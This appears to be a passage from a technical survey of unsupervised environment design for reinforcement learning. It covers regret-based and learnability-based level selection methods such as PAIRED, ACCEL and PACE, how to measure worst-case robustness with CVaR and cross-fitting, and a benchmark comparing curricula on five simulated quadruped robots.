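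Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with an adversary that minimised the agent's return. PAIRED agents solved the two hard hand-made mazes 40 and 18 per cent of the time, while agents trained with the return-minimising adversary solved them 10 and 0 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the experimenters let it push as hard as the robot could, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, as expected when the worst case is an impossible task.

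### Replaying, editing and sampling levels

Training an adversary is difficult because it places dozens of objects before it receives any reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes prioritised level replay, which replaces the adversary with a program that generates random levels, scores each one for how much the agent might still learn from it, and stores the highest-scoring levels. In each episode, the agent replays a stored level with probability p and otherwise plays a new one.

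The original version scored levels by the size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return, and it came with no guarantee of robustness. Jiang and colleagues replaced that score with an estimate of regret and worked out what would then follow. If training settles into an equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is within

2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p)

of the smallest possible value, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the episodes are replays. The margin is then 1, which is no guarantee at all, since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. The margin shrinks to zero only if the agent learns from replayed levels alone. The robust version of the method does this: the agent still plays new levels so that the program can score them, but it does not learn from them. In tests on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks, Jiang and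 colleagues found that it did better than the original, even though the agent was learning from less data.

Replay can only select from the levels that random generation produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing stored ones. In the maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms. After the agent has trained on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. On a set of held-out mazes, ACCEL's interquartile mean success rate (the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of results) was close to 100 per cent, while robust replay, the next best method, stayed below 80 per cent.

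ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. This is plausible for scattered walls, but less so when one extra block can seal off the goal or when adding a locked door means the agent must find a key.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sampling For Learnability, which selects levels by a learnability score instead of estimated regret. With the default settings, the program pauses after every 50 training updates and runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels. It computes the success rate p on each, keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability score, p(1−p), and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

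### What the minimax regret guarantee assumes

PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL have versions of the same guarantee. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the level-maker can gain by changing only its own strategy, the agent has a minimax regret policy. This means its highest regret on any level in Θ is as low as any policy can achieve.

The minimax regret guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a finite game always has an equilibrium but that training may never reach it. In practice, developers stop after a fixed number of steps. PAIRED also needs the adversary and the antagonist to coordinate on the best possible joint response to the protagonist. Without that coordination, an equilibrium implies only that the protagonist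 does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed level space, the assumption that open-ended systems most clearly violate. Adding levels to Θ can raise a policy's largest regret but never lower it. In the three-level example, adding a level where the best return is 1 and policy 2 gets 0.2 would raise policy 2's largest regret from 0.3 to 0.8.

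The proofs use true regret, which requires knowing the best achievable return on each level. Practical methods use an estimate of regret instead, so the policy is robust only to whatever that estimate measures.

Even when every assumption holds, the minimax regret policy is guaranteed only that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. If every policy has a regret of at least 0.9 in some environment, so does the minimax regret policy. The training method is a reason to expect some robustness, but an evaluator still has to test the finished policy.

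### Why learning can stall

Regret compares a policy with the best policy for a single level, and that best policy may depend on information the agent cannot get. Beukman and colleagues show how this can stop an agent from learning. They describe two T-shaped mazes, with the goal at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. The agent cannot tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going to the wrong end earns −1. A policy that always turns left has a regret of 0 in the first maze and 2 in the second. A policy that turns left or right with equal probability earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

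If the environments also include ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, regret in those mazes is at most 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, so the two cases are equally good under minimax regret. A generator that searches for the highest regret keeps producing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and almost stops producing the ordinary mazes where the agent could improve.

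Beukman and colleagues confirmed this with a version of robust replay that used exact regret, which rules out poor regret estimates as the cause. It trained its agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did badly on a standard set of held-out mazes. They also built a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which one it is, and on others it has to guess, with rewards and penalties ten times as large. Guessing at random has a regret of almost 20 on the hidden levels, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust replay trained its agent almost exclusively on the hidden levels, and the agent failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see which one it was.

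The proposed remedy, the Bayesian level-perfect refinement of minimax regret, works in rounds. The first round is the ordinary game between agent and level-maker, which produces a minimax regret policy and a set of levels that the level-maker uses. The refinement then freezes the agent's behaviour for any sequence of observations and actions that could arise on those levels. In the next round, the level-maker must choose from the remaining levels, and the agent minimises its largest regret on them by changing only the behaviour that is still free. The rounds continue until the level-maker has used every level.

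In the T-maze example, the first round fixes the agent's coin-toss choice. Ordinary mazes look different to the agent, so the second round can still train its behaviour in them. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves the policy's regret on earlier levels unchanged and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. Regret on the later levels may not be the lowest possible, because some of them may begin with the same observations as an earlier level, where the policy is already fixed.

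Agents trained with ReMiDi, an algorithm that approximates this procedure, pulled the right lever every time it was visible and guessed as well as possible when it was not. ReMiDi too has strong requirements, because every round is supposed to reach equilibrium and the algorithm needs information about which sequences of events are possible on which levels. The experiments were designed to expose stalling. Beukman and colleagues note that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on all the levels and partly because the regret estimates were inaccurate. They expect it to get worse as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

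Two policies with the same largest regret can be very different in quality, so an evaluator should also look at regret on the other levels. Where possible, the evaluator should also compare the policy with the best policy that has the same information. The coin-tossing policy in the T-maze does as well as that policy.

### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best return

Errors in the estimated best return can change a ranking. Suppose a newly discovered shortcut on level A of the three-level example raises the best known return there from 1 to 1.2. Policy 1's largest regret stays at 0.4 and policy 2's rises to 0.5, so policy 1 now ranks above policy 2.

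An exact solver avoids this problem in environments simple enough to have one. In a grid maze, breadth-first search finds the shortest route, and the length of that route determines the best return. If the shortest route takes 10 steps and the policy takes 40, with a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's regret is just under 0.25. However, the solver uses the whole map, while an agent that sees only nearby cells has to explore, so some of the agent's regret may be unavoidable, as in the T-maze.

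When no solver exists, a second agent can provide the reference, as the antagonist does in PAIRED. Apart from sampling error, its average return cannot exceed the best possible average, so the gap between its average return and that of the agent being evaluated is a lower bound on true regret. A weak second agent makes this bound loose. For example, if both agents fail a level that a better one could solve, the estimated regret is zero. Training a competent reference also takes a lot of compute. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when compute is limited, more accurate estimates leave enough for fewer levels.

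The cheapest estimates use only the agent itself. Many agents learn a value function V, which predicts the return still to come from the current observation. At each step the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at step t. The error is positive when a step turns out better than V predicted. Positive value loss adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the episode:

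PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0).

The inner sum runs from step t to the end, and λ sets how quickly the weights shrink. Maximum Monte Carlo instead uses R_max, the highest return that the agent has so far obtained on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

Jiang and colleagues introduced positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo as estimates of regret and acknowledged that both are biased. Positive value loss depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Maximum Monte Carlo reduces that dependence by using the return from the agent's best attempt so far.

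Both estimates can miss levels with high regret and give positive scores to levels the agent has mastered. If the best return on a level is 0.9 and the agent has never solved it, the true regret is 0.9. But R_max is 0, V is close to 0 and nothing surprising happens during the episode, so both estimates are about zero. If the agent instead gets the best return of 0.9 every time but V still predicts 0.5, the true regret is zero, yet both estimates are positive because the agent keeps doing better than V predicts.

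### A test of the common estimates

Rutherford and colleagues tested how these estimates behave using a simulated wheeled robot that navigates to a goal with laser range readings. They ran the best agent trained by replay with maximum Monte Carlo on random levels, then selected 2,500 of those levels, spread evenly over 10 bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent on each selected level again, for as many steps as in training and in 10 parallel copies, and compared the scores with the success rates.

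Maximum Monte Carlo was unrelated to learnability and tended slightly to rise with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already solved scored as high as levels it was still learning.

The lack of a relationship with learnability is weaker evidence against the regret estimates than it seems, because even a perfect estimate could show none. On solvable levels with a single reward for success, true regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. When success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 1 − p has zero linear correlation with learnability, p(1−p). The estimates' tendency to rise with the success rate is stronger evidence against them, because a good estimate should fall as the agent succeeds more often.

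The levels that each method stored during training are more informative. The table shows averages over all of training and three runs. The highest possible learnability score is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Stored by replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 |
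| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| All random levels that Sampling For Learnability tried | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Levels that Sampling For Learnability kept | 0.22 | 0.59 |

By this measure, the levels stored by the replay methods were hardly better than random ones. The methods seem to have filtered out many of the levels that the agent always failed, and filled their stores with levels it had already mastered.

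Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value estimates, since a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can hardly predict its return. They did not test this directly, but two experiments show that the estimates are at fault, not regret itself. When they trained only on solvable levels and scored each one by 1 − p, the agent did as well as with Sampling For Learnability. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with the learnability score also improved both replay and ACCEL.

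There are three justifications for scoring a task by p(1−p), where p is the agent's probability of success. First, if only success earns a reward, p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. Second, Tzannetos and colleagues had already derived the same formula for two simple learning problems, where choosing the task with the highest score gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. Third, p(1−p) is the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on the task.

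p(1−p) is not uniquely right, since a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better on the robot task. Treating all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than p(1−p) but better than replay and ACCEL, so a good part of the gain must come from just dropping the levels that the agent always solves or always fails.

In the main comparison on the robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates over random solvable levels. Sampling For Learnability did better on each agent's worst levels, which Rutherford and colleagues measured with CVaR. Its extra test runs added little training time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel. Training on the single-robot task took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary replay and 84 for robust replay. The extra runs would add much more time on a slow simulator or a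 real robot.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict the score to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. The score also gives zero to levels that are feasible but not yet solved, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* argues that difficult but important cases are likely to be among them. Sampling error makes this worse, because an agent that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts will fail 10 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and the level will then score zero. The score doesn't solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that chooses at random there succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the highest possible score even though the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

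### Newer scores

Mitsides and colleagues later used the learnability score to choose among their generated Craftax levels, citing the evidence against the older estimates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* trains a classifier to predict which levels are feasible and uses its prediction to approximate the best achievable result. Other later work, such as *TRACED* (2025), has returned to estimating regret.

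Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that an agent usually does worse than it expected on a hard level, whereas positive value loss rewards levels where it does better. Their estimate is based on promising positions that the agent reached but failed to use. Suppose V predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze. The agent comes within sight of the goal, where V predicts 0.8, and then wanders off. If V is right and the environment is deterministic, a policy that repeated the agent's first moves could expect about 0.8 (ignoring discounting), so the regret is at least 0.5. If V is too optimistic, however, an impossible level can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved, so the method again overlooks levels that are feasible but unsolved.

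Mead and colleagues tested the estimate on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key, but in a few the door blocks the only route. Replay did very poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly. They suggest that the final outcome of an episode may carry too little information when a rare feature makes a level much harder. No single score has been best in every environment, and a result from open mazes may not hold in mazes with doors.

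PACE, which Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PACE*, drops both regret and success rates. It scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent. The program runs the agent on the level, makes a trial update to the policy's parameters w, measures the size of the change and then discards the update. The score is

S = (1/α) · ‖w_new − w_old‖²,

where α is the step size. The reasoning is short. Let J be the agent's expected return on the level. For a small update, the improvement in J is approximately the gradient ∇J multiplied by the change in w. If the update follows the gradient exactly, the change in w is α∇J. The gradient is then (w_new − w_old)/α, and substituting this gives S.

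Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation, not as a description of real training, where the update only roughly follows the gradient. A program also has to estimate the gradient from a few episodes, and the expected squared size of a noisy estimate is the squared size of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. A level with erratic rewards can therefore score highly even if training on it achieves nothing on average.

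PACE still performed well. On 12 hand-made mazes, its interquartile mean success rate was 96.4 per cent, against 80.8 per cent for ordinary replay, the strongest baseline. On Craftax, its normalised score was 0.694, against 0.618 for robust replay, but the confidence intervals (0.532 to 0.850 and 0.361 to 0.832) overlap heavily. Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with domain randomisation, both versions of replay and ACCEL, but not with Sampling For Learnability, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is better.

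### Why a good training signal can be a poor evaluation score

Yuan and colleagues used success rates and rewards on fixed levels, rather than S, to show that PACE agents were better. This was the right choice, because S is near zero whenever an agent's parameters barely change. That happens when an agent has mastered a level and has nothing left to learn, but it may also happen when an agent never gets any reward. The learnability score has the same property. Agents that solve every level and agents that fail every level both score 0, while a mediocre agent that solves each level half the time scores 0.25.

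These scores indicate what an agent should practise next, which depends on the agent. Two agents also end up with different stores of levels, so their average scores are not comparable, as in co-evolution. When regret is estimated from the agent's own value function, an agent that fails where that function predicts failure appears to have no regret. Training can tolerate errors like these as long as enough useful levels get through, but in an evaluation they can make a bad agent look good.

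Conversely, an accurate evaluation score can be a poor guide for training. Failure rate is a sensible metric to report, but when Rutherford and colleagues used it to choose training levels without first removing the unsolvable ones, the agent did poorly, because unsolvable levels have the highest failure rate.

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, bring the two roles closer together. Their level generator, a "teacher" that learns by trial and error, observes the agent's performance on a fixed set of evaluation levels. It earns a reward for the total improvement on that set, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven:

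R = Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η · cv.

Here pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the agent's performance on evaluation level i before and after a period of training, cv measures how uneven the changes are relative to their average, and η sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the other scores, this one rewards real progress on a stable set of evaluation levels. But the teacher is now directly rewarded for finding training levels that raise performance on those particular evaluation levels, so the evaluation levels can no longer serve as an independent test. Li and colleagues therefore keep a second set of levels for the final comparison.

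Regret can still be a good evaluation score if the reference comes from outside the agent. Samvelyan used it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a policy trained to play simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and alters stored game situations, keeping those where TiZero has higher regret relative to a reference policy. If a reference policy averages 0.4 more reward than TiZero in some situation, TiZero's true regret there is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. If the gap is zero, TiZero may be playing perfectly, or the reference policy may share its weakness. Regret also depends only on the reward as written, so it would not reveal a proxy goal that earns the same reward.

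## Measuring robustness across generated environments

A mean success rate can hide levels on which an agent always fails. Suppose two delivery robots each succeed on 95 per cent of attempts over a large random sample of levels. The first fails one attempt in twenty on every level, while the second always fails on 5 per cent of levels and always succeeds on the rest. Retrying a failed level usually works for the first robot but never for the second.

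CVaR, the mean success rate on a policy's worst levels, distinguishes the two robots. On their worst 5 per cent of levels, the erratic robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the brittle robot always fails. This only works if the tester groups episodes by level. Researchers often apply CVaR to single episodes instead. At 5 per cent, both robots would then score zero, because each fails 5 per cent of its episodes.

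### Testing an agent on its own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues turned this idea into a test protocol. The tester samples 10,000 random solvable levels, runs the policy for 10 episodes on each, and selects the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates. The tester then runs the policy again on those levels, and the mean success rate in the new episodes is the CVaR at α. Rutherford and colleagues did this for several training runs and reported the mean and standard error across runs for a range of α values. At α = 100, the CVaR is the mean success rate over the whole sample.

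Rutherford and colleagues preferred this to the usual test on hand-designed levels for two reasons. Hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so a score on them does not represent performance in general. They also fail to test the main claim of unsupervised environment design, that it makes agents robust to the worst solvable levels. The first reason is less persuasive because a random generator's level distribution is often arbitrary too. Rutherford and colleagues accept that hand-designed levels show how agents do on tasks relevant to people, and they reported results on both kinds of test.

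In mazes with 60 walls, most training methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but Sampling For Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst sampled ones. In the robot navigation task, the methods had similar means, but Sampling For Learnability kept its lead over a wide range of values of α. Both comparisons used 10 training runs per method, more than many studies use.

Scores on the worst levels do not always add information beyond the average. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same protocol with 10 runs per method. In mazes, where regret can be computed exactly, a method trained on regret did far better than the others on the worst levels. In Craftax and in XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid games with varying rules, the CVaR results roughly matched the ordinary ones. This may be because scores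 there were further from the ceiling, and an average well short of 100 per cent already reflects many hard levels.

Success rates also count all failures equally, so a robot that stops short of its goal and a robot that runs into someone both score zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks, and it defines CVaR over a loss, such as the penalty for breaking a constraint. A tester who can record collisions or damage should also compute a tail measure of them.

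### Why the worst levels need a second run

The second run in the protocol corrects a selection bias that can be very large. Suppose every level is equally hard and the policy's true success rate is 0.5 on all of them. The true CVaR is then 0.5 at any α. But if the tester runs four episodes per level, luck alone will produce some levels that look bad. The binomial distribution gives the share of levels with each number of successes:

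| Successes in four episodes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of levels | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The worst quarter, or 4/16 of the levels, consists of the 1/16 with no successes and another 3/16 with one success, a rate of 0.25. Their average is

(1/16 · 0 + 3/16 · 0.25) / (4/16) = 0.1875.

A tester who uses the same episodes to rank and score the levels would therefore report a CVaR of about 0.19 for a policy that succeeds half the time on every level.

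Ten episodes per level reduce the bias but don't remove it. Out of every 1,024 levels, the expected numbers with zero, one, two, three and four successes are 1, 10, 45, 120 and 210. The worst quarter is 256 levels, made up of all those with three successes or fewer and 80 of those with four. They average

(0·1 + 1·10 + 2·45 + 3·120 + 4·80) / 256 ≈ 3.05

successes out of 10, so the reading is about 0.30. The bias grows as α shrinks. With the same 10 episodes, the worst 1 per cent of levels would read about 0.09.

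Fresh episodes remove this distortion because bad luck in the first run has no influence on the second. The selected levels still have a true success rate of 0.5, so the new episodes will average 0.5 in expectation. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) uses a version of this method called cross-fitting, which runs every level in two separate passes of four episodes, ranks the levels on one pass and scores them on the other, then swaps the passes and averages the two results. In the paper's simulation of 2,000 levels with a true success rate of 0.5, scoring levels on the same pass used to rank them gave 0.19, while cross-fitting gave 0.49, which is within sampling error of the true rate.

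Cross-fitting errs in the opposite direction, because a short first pass cannot reliably identify the worst levels, and the easier ones it selects by mistake raise the score. Suppose the policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a tenth of the levels and 90 per cent of the time on the rest. The true CVaR at 10 per cent is 0.20. With four episodes per pass, cross-fitting gives about 0.30 on average, because roughly one in seven of the selected levels is an easy one on which the policy did badly by chance in the first pass. With 10 episodes per pass, the average falls to about 0.21.

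This error is more worrying for safety because it makes a policy look more robust than it is. An easy precaution is to report both the same-pass score and the cross-fitted score. On average, the same-pass score is too low and the cross-fitted score is too high or exactly right, so the true value for the sampled levels usually lies between them. If the gap is wide, the tester needs more episodes per level.

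### Five walking robots and fourteen curricula

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas developed cross-fitting for a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots, published in October 2026. The benchmark has five robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot and W01-TEK, which was built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Most earlier comparisons of these training methods used mazes, grid worlds and two-dimensional walkers.

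A level is a patch of terrain described by eight numbers, which set its slope, the height and width of its stairs, the height and spacing of its bumps, the width of its gaps, and the height and size of its blocks. A difficulty setting d flattens any level θ by moving it towards level ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d · (θ − θ_flat).

The terrain is flat at d = 0 and unchanged at d = 1. The robots walk without a camera or terrain map. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance, scaled to its size, from where it started.

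Gilewicz and colleagues trained each robot five times with each of 14 curricula, for a total of 350 training runs. Three curricula draw random terrain, one at full difficulty, one at a tenth of full difficulty and one at a mixture of difficulties. A fourth, taken from robotics practice, gives each group of simulated robots one random terrain, starts with a flattened version, and raises or lowers the difficulty as the group succeeds or struggles. The other ten are two forms of level replay, four versions of ACCEL and four of PAIRED. All 14 train the same kind of agent for the same number of simulated steps.

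One set of test levels contains 2,048 random terrains, each at a quarter and at half of full difficulty, and another contains 2,048 at full difficulty. The held-out suite has seven kinds of structured terrain, such as staircases, trenches and waves, at four strengths each. Some of this terrain is outside the training range. Its trenches are up to 20 centimetres wide, while the gaps in training never exceed 6 centimetres (both scaled to the robot's size). A test on flat ground checks that a robot can still walk normally.

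Gilewicz and colleagues use random levels at a quarter of full difficulty as their main test set, because the robots rarely complete harder ones. At full difficulty, the best curriculum's success rate was 43.5 per cent on W01-TEK, 19.1 per cent on Go1 and at most 5 per cent on the other three robots. They had set the terrain ranges using W01-TEK, so the same range of levels was reasonable for that robot and nearly impossible for others.

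### No curriculum led everywhere

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. "Random" means the main set of random levels.

| Robot | Full-difficulty random training, random | Easy random training, random | Best curriculum, random | Best curriculum, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 | 90.2 | 91.2 (ACCEL with growing edits) | 59.0 (ACCEL with growing edits) |
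| Go1 | 34.9 | 61.6 | 64.0 (ACCEL scored by learning progress) | 45.8 (robotics curriculum) |
| Go2 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 34.1 (robotics curriculum) | 33.4 (ACCEL) |
| Barkour | 20.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 (robotics curriculum) | 45.2 (replay scored by learnability) |
| Spot | 14.9 | 14.1 | 17.9 (PAIRED with mutual imitation) | 23.2 (PAIRED with mutual imitation) |

On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random levels did not do best on held-out terrain. This is weak evidence by itself, because several of the leads are within the noise. The results on the Barkour robot are much stronger evidence. There, the robotics curriculum and ACCEL scored by learning progress reached 60.1 and 59.0 per cent on random levels, but 42.8 and 30.1 per cent on held-out terrain. Replay scored by learnability came first on held-out terrain, but it reached only 31.1 per cent on random levels and would have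 been rejected if those had been the only test.

ACCEL's earlier successes over training on full-difficulty levels could be due to its editing and selection or just to its easy start. On random levels, the easy start seems to be enough. Training on easy random terrain with no selection beat ordinary ACCEL on Go1 (61.6 against 53.7 per cent) and roughly matched it on W01-TEK.

The main test set, at a quarter of full difficulty, resembles the easy training levels more than the hard ones. This similarity does not fully explain the advantage of easy training, because agents trained on easy levels also did better on Go1 at full difficulty, with 13.2 per cent against 3.9 for agents trained on exactly that distribution. Agents that start on very hard terrain probably fall too soon to learn much.

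ACCEL compares more favorably on held-out terrain. It scored higher there than easy random training on all five robots, by 6 to 10 points on every robot except W01-TEK. Mixing difficulties at random closed all of the gap on W01-TEK and part of it on the others. Separating the effect of choosing levels from the effect of starting with easy ones required these two simple controls.

CVaR added little to these rankings. On every robot except Spot, the curricula that did best on the worst quarter of the main random levels were among those with the best means. On W01-TEK, ACCEL with growing edits had a mean success rate and a cross-fitted CVaR of 91.2 per cent, so the ranking identified no levels that were reliably worse than the others. Without cross-fitting, ranking and scoring levels on the same four episodes would give a CVaR of about 71 per cent even if every level had that same 91.2 per cent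 success rate, which would falsely suggest a weakness.

The opposite error appears on Barkour at full difficulty. None of the robot's 70 trained policies had any successes in a pass on about four in ten of those levels, so true success on the worst quarter should be close to zero. The robotics curriculum's cross-fitted CVaR was nevertheless 2.3 per cent, compared with a mean of 5.0 per cent. Most levels tie at zero after four episodes, so the tester cannot separate the hopeless levels from the merely hard ones.

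### Capability envelopes

An operator who wants to know whether a robot can climb a particular kerb can learn more from a capability envelope than from a success rate of 60 per cent on random terrain. The envelope is the largest value of a terrain feature at which the robot still succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the tester keeps every other feature flat, raises the chosen feature in six equal steps to the end of its range, runs 64 levels at each step, and interpolates between steps.

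Go1's envelope for climbing stairs was 3.0 centimetres per step after full-difficulty random training and 4.1 after the robotics curriculum. No curriculum enabled Go1 to cross a gap wider than 2.7 centimetres, or Go2 or Spot to cross any gap. These lengths are in the benchmark's reference units, which scale with the size of the robot. A single success rate would not show that a robot copes well with slopes but cannot cross a small trench.

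Envelopes do not depend on how often a generator produces each feature, but testing one feature at a time misses combinations, such as a step at the top of a slope. When a robot reaches the end of the tested range, as almost every W01-TEK policy did on rough ground, the result is only a lower limit on what it can do.

The 50 per cent threshold is also lenient for a safety test, and it does not mean the same thing for every robot. Some walking commands in the test include turns that bring the robot back towards its start, so even a robot that followed its commands perfectly would cover the required distance in only about 62 per cent of episodes on Spot and 70 per cent on Go1, compared with 95 per cent on Barkour. A Spot policy at the threshold is therefore much closer to perfect than a Barkour policy at the threshold. One version of PAIRED succeeded in only 38.7 per cent of episodes on Go1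 even on flat ground, so all its envelopes were zero and do not show which terrain is hard for it. To find out what a robot can safely cross, an operator would do better to record falls separately and set a much stricter limit on them.

### Comparing two methods level by level

Two methods with similar average performance may succeed on the same levels or on different ones. To distinguish these cases, Rutherford and colleagues compute each method's success rate on every sampled level, averaged over training runs. They draw a grid in which each cell counts the levels that one method solves x per cent of the time and the other y per cent. In the navigation task, both methods nearly always succeeded on most levels. Sampling For Learnability did better on more of the remaining levels than the other method did, though each did better on some.

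Counting wins this way is misleading unless we allow for chance. Gilewicz and colleagues ran 40 episodes per method on each level, eight from each of five training runs. Suppose two identical policies have a true success rate of 50 per cent on a level. After 40 episodes each, they will tie about 9 per cent of the time, so each will appear to win on about 45 per cent of such levels. Their observed success rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

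The benchmark reports the average per-level gap between two methods' success rates, along with the gap expected from chance alone. To calculate the chance gap, Gilewicz and colleagues assume that both methods have the same true success rate on each level, equal to the average of their observed rates, and compute the expected difference from the binomial distribution. If the observed gap is no larger than the chance gap, the methods are indistinguishable level by level.

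A larger gap is harder to interpret because the calculation accounts for chance in the test episodes but not in training. Another five runs of the same method would produce somewhat different policies, and comparing the two sets of runs would show how large that effect is.

### How far the robot results extend

Every result in the benchmark comes from one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with one set of training settings. A different algorithm might learn more from hard terrain and benefit less from an easy start. The Go1 and Barkour policies were still improving when training stopped, so the rankings for those two robots could change with a longer run. The benchmark also approximates Sampling For Learnability by using its learnability score in an ordinary replay method.

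Five training runs per curriculum is a small sample when some runs fail completely. PAIRED with mutual imitation averaged 70.3 per cent on W01-TEK, with a standard deviation of 26.4. A single failed run may explain this spread, because the method's envelope figures for rough ground are what one would get if four runs reached the end of the range and the fifth failed at the first step.

The spread also affects the benchmark's main summary, which lists a "top group" for each robot and set of levels. The group contains the curriculum with the best mean and every other curriculum that is not significantly worse in a statistical test. PAIRED with mutual imitation is in the W01-TEK top group on the main random levels because its results vary so much. Easy random training is not in the group, though it scored 90.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7. A method can therefore be in the top group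 because it is good or because its results are too noisy to rule it out.

Gilewicz and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. In their summary, they compare 13 curricula against the best one in each of 20 combinations of robot and level set. That makes 260 tests at the 5 per cent level, so about 13 would be significant by chance even if all the curricula were equally good. The number of false positives would probably be higher, because picking the best of 14 noisy averages and then testing against it repeats the selection problem that affects CVaR. This objection does not threaten the large effects, such as the gain from easy training on Barkour, but it makes the exact counts of how often each curriculum was in the top group (13 of 20 for the robotics curriculum and 11 for ACCEL) much less reliable.

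The ranking of the curricula also depended on the robot. It was similar on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, but the ranking on Spot was unrelated to these or partly reversed. PAIRED with mutual imitation came first on every Spot test but succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on Go2's main random levels.

All these averages describe training methods, but a company that deploys a robot installs one trained policy. The average over five runs may not describe any of the five resulting policies. To evaluate the deployed policy, a tester should run it on many levels and report the uncertainty from sampling levels and episodes. Extra training runs instead help estimate how likely the method is to produce a bad policy next time.

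### CVaR depends on how the levels were sampled

CVaR still depends on the sampling distribution, and changing that distribution can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the main random levels of W01-TEK, ACCEL had a CVaR of 89.2 per cent when it scored levels by learning progress and 84.4 per cent when it scored them by learnability. At full difficulty, the same trained policies had CVaRs of 17.3 per cent for learning progress and 23.6 per cent for learnability.

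Rutherford and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated their test with at most half as many obstacles. Sampling For Learnability kept its lead in the navigation task, but in the mazes the methods performed very similarly. Sampling For Learnability's earlier advantage in the mazes therefore depended on sampling mazes with many walls.

An equivalent definition makes the dependence exact. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as the expected result under the worst reweighting of the original distribution, within limits. For levels, with α written as a fraction, this is

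CVaR_α(π) = min_Q Σ_θ Q(θ) · p_θ(π), where Q(θ) ≤ P(θ)/α for every θ.

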